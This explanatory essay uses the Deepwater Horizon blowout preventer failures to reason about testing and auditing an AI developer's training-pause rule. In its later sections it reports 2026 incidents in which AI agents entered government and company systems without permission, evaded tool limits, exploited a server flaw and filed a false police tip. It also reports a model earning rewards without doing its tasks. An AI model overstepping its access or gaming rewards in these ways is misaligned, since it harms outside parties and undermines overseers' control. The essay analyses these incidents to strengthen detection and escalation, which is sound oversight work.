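A blowout preventer is a stack of seals and cutting tools that sits on top of a well and can close it. Deepwater Horizon's was 57 feet tall, weighed roughly 400 tons and stood on the seabed under about 5,000 feet of water. Most of its parts could only seal the gap around the drill pipe. The last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades meant to cut through the pipe and seal the whole well.

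The crew could close the blades by pressing buttons on the rig. If a fire or explosion cut the rig's connections to the preventer, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close them instead. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the deadman acted only after losing three things: electrical power and communication from the rig, communication between its own two control units, and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

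The two control units, called the blue pod and the yellow pod, each had two computers. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and the two in a pod shared a 27-volt battery. In an emergency, each computer would send current from the 27-volt battery through its own wire coil around a valve. The magnetic field would open the valve, and pressurized fluid would drive the blades together. One coil was enough to open a valve, so any one of the four computers should have been able to close the blades.

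### Faults that canceled each other out

The blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak to open the valve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames missing or disconnected wires, which made the pod act as though it had lost contact with the rig. The pod then used its battery to monitor the hydraulic pressure until the battery ran down. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), put more weight on the battery's age. Transocean, which maintained the preventer, had a policy of changing these batteries every year but had not changed this one since November 2007.

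The valve in the yellow pod had two coils to make it more reliable, but somebody had wired one of them backward. Either coil could open the valve on its own. When both had current, their magnetic fields canceled out and the valve stayed shut, so it could work only if one coil failed.

A 9-volt battery in the yellow pod was weak, and the Chemical Safety Board thinks it was probably too weak to work in the cold water on the seabed. If so, only one coil had current on April 20, and the valve opened. Tests after the accident fit this explanation. Investigators ran the yellow pod's emergency sequence three times. The blades closed each time, but the first time only after a delay, which the board believes lasted until the 9-volt battery died.

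If this is right, a technician who had replaced the 9-volt battery without checking the wiring would have disabled the yellow pod.

### Why earlier tests missed the faults

The preventer had a low-pressure control for closing the blades on an empty well and a high-pressure control for cutting pipe, which takes much more force. The crew's weekly tests covered the low-pressure control but not the high-pressure one, which US rules did not require anyone to test. The deadman used the high-pressure control, which had its own valve, so the blades could close in every weekly test for years without revealing anything about the miswired valve.

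In the manufacturer's test for the valve, a technician sends current through each coil separately and then through both together. The miswired valve would have passed the separate tests but failed the combined one. Transocean had a similar procedure, but neither the agency nor the court found evidence that anyone had followed it after the valve was last rebuilt, in February 2010.

That month, the manufacturer also warned Transocean that the batteries in a spare pod had run down in less than a year. On February 19, a supervisor tried to check the blue pod's battery but couldn't while the preventer was on the well. Five days later, another supervisor told the rig's manager that the blue pod's batteries dated from 2007. The court found no evidence that Transocean did anything more about them. Transocean's own handbook called for a full test of the deadman before the preventer was lowered to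 the seabed, and that test could have revealed the battery problem.

But even a full run might not have exposed every fault. The sequence finishes if one of the four computers works, so the crew could see a successful test even if the other three had failed. The Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that the industry's revised standard still allowed this. The manufacturer's factory test was better because it checked each computer separately and cut the power and hydraulic pressure in both orders.

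Testers can also misunderstand their own equipment. During the first forensic tests, investigators used switches that they believed sent current to either one coil or both. Later work showed that the two settings were reversed, so the investigators had to reinterpret their results.

### When the blades closed

The official accounts differ on whether the deadman worked. BP's investigators thought faults in both pods had very likely disabled it, according to a summary by Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), a blog on offshore safety. They believed the blades probably closed later, when an underwater robot set off another of the preventer's emergency functions. Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), which the US offshore regulator commissioned, also finds it more likely that the robot's intervention closed the blades, on the morning of April 22, but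 does not rule out that the deadman did.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded in June 2014 that the deadman most likely closed the blades on April 20, through the yellow pod. Three months later, the court found that it had not, and that the blades first closed at 7:48 a.m. on April 22.

Much of this disagreement is about one 9-volt battery. The court found that all the batteries except the blue pod's 27-volt one had enough charge when investigators tested them. The Chemical Safety Board replies, in effect, that early tests of the 9-volt battery put too little load on it, since a battery of this type shows a normal voltage until something draws current from it. The battery failed a later test that reproduced its normal load. The realistic load is a good reason to prefer the later test, but that test took place about a year after the explosion, and the battery could have weakened in the meantime.

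Everyone agrees that when the blades did close, the drill pipe was off-center and partly outside them, so they could not seal the well. The court found that the pipe was probably still centered on April 20 and that a working deadman would have sealed the well. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the deadman did operate and made things worse. On its account, the crew had stopped the flow minutes before the explosion by closing a seal around the pipe. This left the pressure far higher inside the pipe than outside, which bent the pipe. When the deadman fired, the blades punctured the pipe and the oil began to flow again.

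No electrical test could have revealed that problem. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) notes that testers apparently only cut pipe at the surface, while it hung straight and under tension. It also cites a 2002 study in which five of seven preventers cut pipe and sealed in the workshop. After the researchers allowed for the extra pressure at depth, only three of six could cut the pipe. The report recommends testing preventers under the most demanding conditions they would meet in an emergency. Crews don't do this routinely, and it is expensive because cutting pipe can damage the blades.

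### The chance of failure between tests

A standby system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it won't work when someone needs it. Suppose that faults arise at an average rate of λ (lambda) a month and stay hidden until the next test. Suppose also that a complete test every T months finds all of them and that technicians repair them immediately.

Right after a test, the system has no faults. After t months, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, it will come on average halfway between two tests. The average probability of failure is therefore about:

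λT/2

With λ = 0.005, a fault arises about once in 200 months, or 17 years. If the company tests the system once a year, the probability of failure averages 0.005 × 12 / 2 = 0.03, or 3 percent, rising from close to zero on the day after a test to nearly 6 percent on the day before the next. If nobody tests the system for eight years, the chance that it contains a hidden fault reaches 38 percent, even though faults arise at the same rate.

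The formula assumes that the test finds everything. Suppose instead that the yearly test can find only 60 percent of faults, and that the other 40 percent stay hidden until an overhaul every 60 months. Each group of faults then has its own rate and its own interval:

(0.6 × 0.005 × 12 / 2) + (0.4 × 0.005 × 60 / 2) = 0.018 + 0.060 = 0.078

The average probability of failure is now about 7.8 percent. Six percentage points of that come from faults that the yearly test can't find, so testing more often wouldn't reduce that part.

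| Share of faults the test can find | Time between tests | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 12 months | 3.0 percent |
| 60 percent | 12 months | 7.8 percent |
| 60 percent | 6 months | 6.9 percent |
| 60 percent | 1 month | 6.2 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 months | 4.2 percent |

Running the weaker test every month takes 12 times the work of running a 90 percent test once a year, and still leaves a company worse off. The preventer's weekly tests had this weakness, because repeating them would never have exercised the high-pressure valve.

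People easily overestimate how much of a system a test covers. In its report on Macondo, the Chemical Safety Board recalls its investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where an alarm should have warned operators that the liquid level was too high. Technicians had tested the alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float was defective and probably could not rise properly on its own, but the rod lifted it every time. The test of the pause rule has the same gap, because it supplies a false score and so does not check whether the evaluation would produce a real one.

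### What a second pod adds

If each pod has a 3 percent chance of failing and their faults are unrelated, multiplying the two chances gives a 0.09 percent chance that both will fail in an emergency, or about one in 1,100. The true figure is a little higher if technicians test both pods on the same day, because both are then most likely to contain a fault just before the next test. Averaged over the time between tests, the chance is λ²T²/3, or 0.12 percent, which is about one in 830.

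Shared causes make it much more likely that both pods will fail together. Suppose one fault in ten affects both pods, perhaps because the same technician made the same mistake twice. Both pods will then fail in about one emergency in 250. On Deepwater Horizon, both pods had wiring faults and weak batteries, and the same company maintained both. Det Norske Veritas recommended that the industry examine how a single event could disable several backup systems.

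The pause rule also has a backup if either the risk officer or a deputy can order a halt. A drill can succeed because the risk officer orders the halt on time, even if the deputy doesn't know they can order one. The auditor should therefore test each person separately, with the other out of reach. Both could still fail together if they report to a chief executive who doesn't want to hear that a threshold has been crossed.

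### What a run of clean tests proves

In June 2003, Deepwater Horizon's blades cut through drill pipe larger than they could reliably cut according to the manufacturer's guide. The Chemical Safety Board points out that this one success does not show they could do so reliably. A standard calculation can measure how much evidence of reliability a single success provides, which is very little.

If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

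p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is called the 95 percent upper bound. After 12 clean tests, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent. In other words, a system that failed more than one time in five would still have a 5 percent chance of passing 12 tests in a row. (This does not mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being better than that, which would also depend on what we believed before the tests.)

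| Clean tests in a row | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 12 | 22 percent |
| 59 | Just under 5 percent |
| 299 | Just under 1 percent |

A company that held one drill a month would need almost five years to reach 59 drills and 25 years to reach 299. Norway's offshore industry guideline requires some simpler functions of a preventer, such as sealing around a pipe, to fail less than once in 100 uses, but it sets no figure for cutting pipe and sealing the well. Companies can't realistically demonstrate the required reliability by counting successful tests of the whole system, so they also rely on assumptions about the reliability of each component.

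The pause rule has never been tested or called on. Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that the rule is sound, and would fail 5 percent of the time, or weak, and would fail 50 percent of the time. The auditor then learns for certain that no model crossed the threshold all year. Either rule would have sat idle, so the odds remain even, and ten such years would not change them.

One realistic test would change the chance that the rule is sound more than ten years without it firing would. If the rule works in the test, that chance rises from 50 to 66 percent, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) is about 0.66. Four successes in a row would raise it to 93 percent. A failure in the first test would reduce it from 50 to 9 percent.

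In practice, the auditor usually has only an empty escalation log and can rarely be certain that no model crossed the threshold. An empty log can count slightly against the rule. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crossing in any year, and staff would report 90 percent of crossings under a sound rule but only 40 percent under a weak one. The log would then be empty in 82 percent of years under the sound rule and 92 percent under the weak one. After one year with an empty log, an auditor who started with even odds should lower the chance that the rule is sound from 50 percent to 47 percent.

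### Where people differ from batteries

Deepwater Horizon's captain, Curt Kuchta, could have sealed the well and released the rig from it by pressing at most two buttons on the bridge. The court found that a properly trained captain would have done so by 9:48 p.m., about a minute before the first explosion. This would have closed the well, but it would not have prevented the explosions, because gas was already above the blowout preventer. By the time someone pressed the buttons a few minutes later, the explosions had destroyed the cables to the preventer.

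The court concluded that Kuchta didn't act in time because he did not believe he had the authority. Even with the rig on fire, he wanted permission from the manager in charge of drilling. Transocean's policies generally put the captain in command during an emergency, but a 2009 letter to the rig's captain added that "Well Control Operations are not an 'emergency'" for this purpose. Kuchta also hadn't received the emergency management training that Transocean required for its captains. An auditor could have found the letter and the missing training in an afternoon, but testing the buttons every day would not have revealed any of these problems.

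The Norwegian guideline excludes this kind of failure because its figures cover only what happens once somebody pushes the button. The Chemical Safety Board doubts that a preventer could achieve a failure rate below one in 100 if the figures included the person, since so many pressures can affect how people respond. The formulas above are even harder to apply to the pause rule, where people carry out most of the steps.

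The upper bound of 22 percent assumes that the 12 drills are independent, which they are not. Twelve drills with the same evaluation lead and much the same scenario mostly test one person's memory of the last drill. If they provide only as much evidence as three independent trials, the upper bound is 63 percent. Varying the scenario, the time of day and the people involved makes each drill more informative.

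Another is that faults don't arise at a steady rate. Batteries run down gradually, but an evaluation lead resigns on a particular day, and a reorganization can break every link in the chain in a week. Drills that the previous lead passed say little about the new one, so fixed test dates are not enough. (Machines can be like this too. The mistake in the yellow pod's valve probably came with its rebuild two months before the explosion.)

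Willingness raises a deeper problem because it can come and go, whereas a broken component stays broken until it is repaired. A chief executive may be willing to halt training in a quiet month and unwilling in the week before a launch. The formula λT/2 assumes that emergencies arrive independently of the control's state. But a company is most likely to train a model past a dangerous threshold when it is pushing hardest to stay ahead, which is also when its leaders will be most reluctant to stop. If the Chemical Safety Board is right about the bent pipe, the blowout preventer failed for a similar reason, since the pressure that made it necessary also pushed the pipe out of the preventer's reach.

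### Setting a test schedule for the pause rule

The arithmetic is still useful for the parts of the pause rule that behave somewhat like equipment. It suggests testing a part more often if it develops faults more quickly. The fault rates below are invented, but a company could estimate its own from staff turnover and the faults found in earlier tests.

| Part of the pause rule | Faults per month | Time between tests | Average chance of a hidden fault |
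|---|---|---|---|
| The contact list and the deputies | 0.05 | 1 month | 2.5 percent |
| Permission to stop the run | 0.02 | 3 months | 3 percent |
| A stop command that works on every machine | 0.01 | 6 months | 3 percent |
| Written authority to order a halt | 0.002 | 12 months | 1.2 percent |

On this schedule, the chance that at least one part has a hidden fault at any given time is about 9 percent. Testing everything once a year would raise it to about 36 percent. The better schedule takes 19 tests a year instead of four, but 16 of them are just calls to the people on the contact list or checks that an engineer's account still has the right permissions.

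These figures assume that each test would catch every fault, so the auditor should spend as much effort on what the tests cover as on how often they run. The auditor can list every way each part could fail and mark which test would catch it. For the stop command, the list might include a copy of the run on another provider's machines, a script that restarts stopped jobs, and an engineer whose permissions cover small jobs but not the largest one. Stopping a small test job would miss all three. The company could check for the first by comparing its list of running jobs with each provider's bills, and for the other two by briefly stopping the real run. If nobody can think of a test for an item, the auditor should list it in the audit report as an untested fault.

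The table has no row for the board's decision to stop training, because nobody could honestly estimate its fault rate. A report that the pause rule had a 9 percent chance of failure would leave out the directors' decision, much as the Norwegian guideline leaves out the person who has to press the button. The 9 percent is only the chance that a halt would fail after the board or the risk officer ordered it, and the auditor should say so next to the number.

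## The AI incidents of 2026 as a first test of escalation

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems or acted on public websites without permission. These incidents did not cross a threshold, so the pause rule would not have applied. But staff still had to notice that something was wrong, tell the right people and decide whether to stop work. Much of this left dated records.

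A warning can arrive late because nobody at the company knew what the model had done (late detection) or because somebody knew and didn't report it promptly (late escalation). An auditor should measure the two separately because they need different fixes, and better monitoring won't make a team report what it finds.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

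Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Those of the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate and the first contact with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarizes press reports.

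| Date in Australia | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Friday, June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal. |
| By Wednesday, August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach. |
| Thursday, September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. |
| Friday, September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check. |
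| Tuesday, September 15 | The team confirms that the weakness exists, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defense. |
| About September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. |
| Tuesday, September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. |

OpenAI learned of the breach no later than August 12, so detection took at most 54 days and escalation took at least 29. The news then took about nine more days to reach the center of government.

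In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach led OpenAI to review billions of past runs, which is how it found the June breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Some of what looks like late detection may therefore have been late escalation. If someone had acted on those signs, the review might have started weeks earlier.

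The later delay came about because OpenAI wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its reason is understandable, since a vague warning about a government server alarms people without helping them. An evaluation lead who repeats a test before telling the risk officer makes the same choice. However, OpenAI's eventual email was only five paragraphs long, and much of it could probably have gone out in August. The weakness was still there when the agency checked in September, so for at least 29 days OpenAI knew about a weakness that other people could have used.

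The public timeline has no entries between August 12 and September 10, the period an internal auditor would most want to examine. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Either Altman had still not been told, weeks after the security team recorded it, or he knew and did not raise it. The auditor would treat the first as a failure of escalation and the second as a decision, and would also ask when the board's safety committee was told.

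Part of the delay happened in Australia, where the email waited almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. OpenAI had no control over this, but it could have telephoned. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, it conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

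### The false murder tip

On July 18, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

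Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) puts the detection two months after the tip, or around September 18, which means escalation took about three weeks. But "two months" is a round figure. If a reviewer first spotted the tip on October 1, escalation took only six days. An auditor would need the time of the reviewer's first note to know which step was slow.

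The order of Anthropic's search explains some of the delay in detection. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Reviewers looked for severe incidents first, which is sensible but means that minor ones are found last.

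A less flattering possible explanation for the delay in escalation is that the police were told when they were because Anthropic was about to publish its report, not because of when it discovered the case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that when Anthropic notified the police on that Wednesday, it also told them that it planned to publish the report on the Friday. The auditor could check this explanation by comparing when Anthropic notified each organization in the report. If it found the cases weeks apart but told everyone in the same few days, the publication date probably determined when it notified them.

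Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained that Anthropic had taken months to inform them. They also noted that such cases involve grieving families and said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true of the tip, but only because it ended up as spam. Anthropic could not have been sure of that before the police looked, which is a good reason not to let a company's own estimate of the harm determine how long it can wait to inform others.

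### A warning that took three days

Anthropic had moved much faster in July, according to the dates in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all of them. By Friday it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. It notified the organizations on Monday, although it had trouble reaching one, and published its account the following Thursday.

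| Incident | From the model's action to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | About two months | About three weeks |
| Anthropic, three incidents reported in July | Three to four months for the earliest | Three days |

Anthropic's July incidents had the slowest detection but the fastest escalation. Measuring only the total delay would make Anthropic's best escalation look like its worst.

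The same company sent both warnings within three months, so skill probably doesn't explain why one took three days and the other three weeks. Severity seems to have sped up the July warning, since a model had taken data from a working database and the harm was plainly serious. The Philadelphia tip was one of many small cases, and some of the others involved government agencies and required a briefing for the White House.

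The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Philadelphia police. Both companies began their searches because of the Hugging Face breach. A model that becomes dangerous during training may never affect anyone else's systems, so there may be no outside event to prompt a search.

### The tests that Anthropic stopped

On October 9, Anthropic announced that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so because its review had found models exploiting a flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around data restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

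Outsiders know less about who decided. Anthropic announced the suspension in the company's name, so the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the head of the evaluation team could have made the decision. A written rule probably didn't require it, since the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern what models can do, not whether a test connects to the internet. The suspension therefore shows that somebody at Anthropic was willing and able to stop this work, but not that a rule would have made them do it.

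An auditor could still ask for the record of the decision, including the date someone first proposed it. Anthropic began finding incidents on July 23 and stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, but it seems to have left other tests online for about 11 more weeks. It may have had no evidence against those tests until September. If it had evidence earlier, the auditor would want to know who weighed it and why they let the tests continue.

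The terms for resuming are also too vague. "Reliably" could mean catching 90 percent of attempts or 99.9 percent, and someone should choose the figure before seeing the results. Anthropic handled this better after the July stop. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company put in place before restarting its internal cybersecurity tests, including software that blocks a suspect action, ends the task and alerts a person.

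### Reporting deadlines in law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use it to show that they meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents. The last column shows when a report on the Medicare breach would have been due if each set of rules had applied and OpenAI had become aware of it on August 12.

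| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | August 27 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York State | August 15 |
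| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 17 |

OpenAI's September 10 email came after all these dates but may not have been late under any of these rules. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the Medicare breach fits the first three kinds, and the fourth would require evidence that the agent deceived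 OpenAI. New York's law, as amended in 2026, covers broadly the same incidents as California's.

The EU code comes closest to applying. An agent that got into a government server and read non-public files might well count as having caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers could argue over whether the breach was serious enough and whether EU rules cover an internal model's actions in Australia. Anthropic's three July incidents raise the same questions, and a five-day limit starting July 24 would have expired on July 29. The Philadelphia tip doesn't seem to fit any of the three sets of rules. Neither does the October suspension, since a company that stops its own tests has not caused an incident.

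These laws also leave two large gaps. None of the deadlines runs until the developer knows about the incident, so the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach would not count, and a company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline. And the reports go to regulators. Even if all three sets of rules had applied and OpenAI had complied, none would have obliged it to tell Services Australia. A company that wants to warn the people affected needs its own rule. (Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time, and its government plans to introduce one in 2027.)

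A model that crossed the pause rule's threshold would not necessarily trigger a legally required report, because a dangerous ability is not in itself an incident. An auditor therefore can't assume that the law will require a report when an internal escalation rule fails.

### Auditing a control after its first use

Once a control has operated, the auditor can inspect what people did. The first step is to build a timeline from records made at the time, such as the reviewer's first note, the message to a manager and the sent email. Accounts written afterward tend to be neater than the events they describe. All times should be in one time zone, since otherwise even the date of the Medicare breach is in doubt.

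The auditor then compares each interval with the company's rule. If the rule gave staff 72 hours to warn an affected organization and they took 29 days, the control failed in operation. If the rule set no time limit, staff didn't break it, and the fault is in the control's design. The auditor may recommend a limit but should not judge the company against one it never adopted.

To find the slowest link, the auditor should consider how avoidable each delay was as well as how long it lasted. Detection was the longer delay in the Medicare case, but the 29 days were easier to avoid because people already had the information. The auditor should also separate working time from waiting time. Suppose the security team spent five days confirming the breach, held the case for 19 days while colleagues looked for similar ones, and then spent five days getting lawyers to approve the email. Doubling the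 speed of the legal review would save two and a half days, while sending a short first notice as soon as the team had confirmed the breach would save 24. The EU code works this way, with a quick initial report and fuller ones later.

The next question is whether the company missed similar events. The Medicare portal was one of several Australian sites involved. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI named the four in September, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth government site. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. A wider search found a fourth, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* indicates how large that search was.

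The auditor can search for missed events in the ways that service auditors search for missed triggers. A second, independent search can also help estimate how many incidents remain. Suppose the company's team finds 12 incidents and an outside team finds 10, of which 8 are on both lists. The company's team found 8 of the outsiders' 10, so it seems to catch about 80 percent. Its 12 incidents would then be 80 percent of the total, which makes the total about 15:

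12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two lists contain 14 different incidents, so about one is still missing, assuming the searches are independent. If both teams use the same software, they will overlook the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low. Anthropic has discussed giving METR access to all the transcripts from the July incidents for an outside review. That review would help most in finding missed incidents if METR also searched runs that Anthropic had cleared.

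The auditor should also read a sample of dismissed warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated settings in which models practice tasks) as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

Last, the auditor retests the control after the repair. Anthropic found that its new tooling blocked every case the company had described in October. This test is necessary but easy, because the developers knew those cases when they built the tooling. The auditor should add cases the developers have not seen, such as a sensitive form on a hospital's website or a request in another language. The retest should also cover the response to an alarm. The auditor could plant an invented incident in the reviewers' queue,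 time how long they take to produce a notice ready to send, and then ring the contacts it names. Doing this on a Saturday would show whether anyone reads the inbox at weekends.

### From a small halt to a training pause

Anthropic's October suspension inconvenienced its evaluation teams and probably made some tests less realistic, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, it did not delay a product. An auditor can't learn much from it about the company's willingness to make a more disruptive halt, because a company that would never stop a training run might still have made this one.

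Making a small halt is weak evidence that a company would stop an expensive training run when it should, while refusing one is much stronger evidence that it would not. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor starts with a 50 percent chance that a company would stop the training run. A company that would stop it has a 95 percent chance of making the small halt, and a company that would not has an 80 percent chance. If the company makes the small halt, the auditor should raise the 50 percent estimate to only 54 percent, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) is about 0.54. If the company refuses, the estimate should fall to 20 percent.

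The delays in escalation are harder to interpret, because a slow response to a minor incident could either understate or exaggerate how slowly a company would react to a grave one. OpenAI took 29 days to send an awkward email, and it might take even longer to deliver news that could stop a training run. But serious events also get attention that small ones don't, as Anthropic's three days in July suggest. The delay over the Medicare breach is more worrying than the one over the Philadelphia tip, because an intrusion into a government server was not minor.

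Better evidence comes from occasions when Anthropic interrupted training itself. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of finding ways to earn rewards without completing its tasks. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

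The February rollback is the closest of these incidents to a pause under the rule. Staff saw a worrying result in a model in training, someone had the authority to act, and the company discarded three days of training it had already paid for. But that is a small loss, and removing the fault probably made the model a better product. The pause rule might require the company to stop work on a model that works perfectly but has become too capable. An auditor should ask who approved the rollback, who argued against it and how long the decision took. If the company needed a week of argument to discard three days of training, it is unlikely to agree quickly to a three-month pause.
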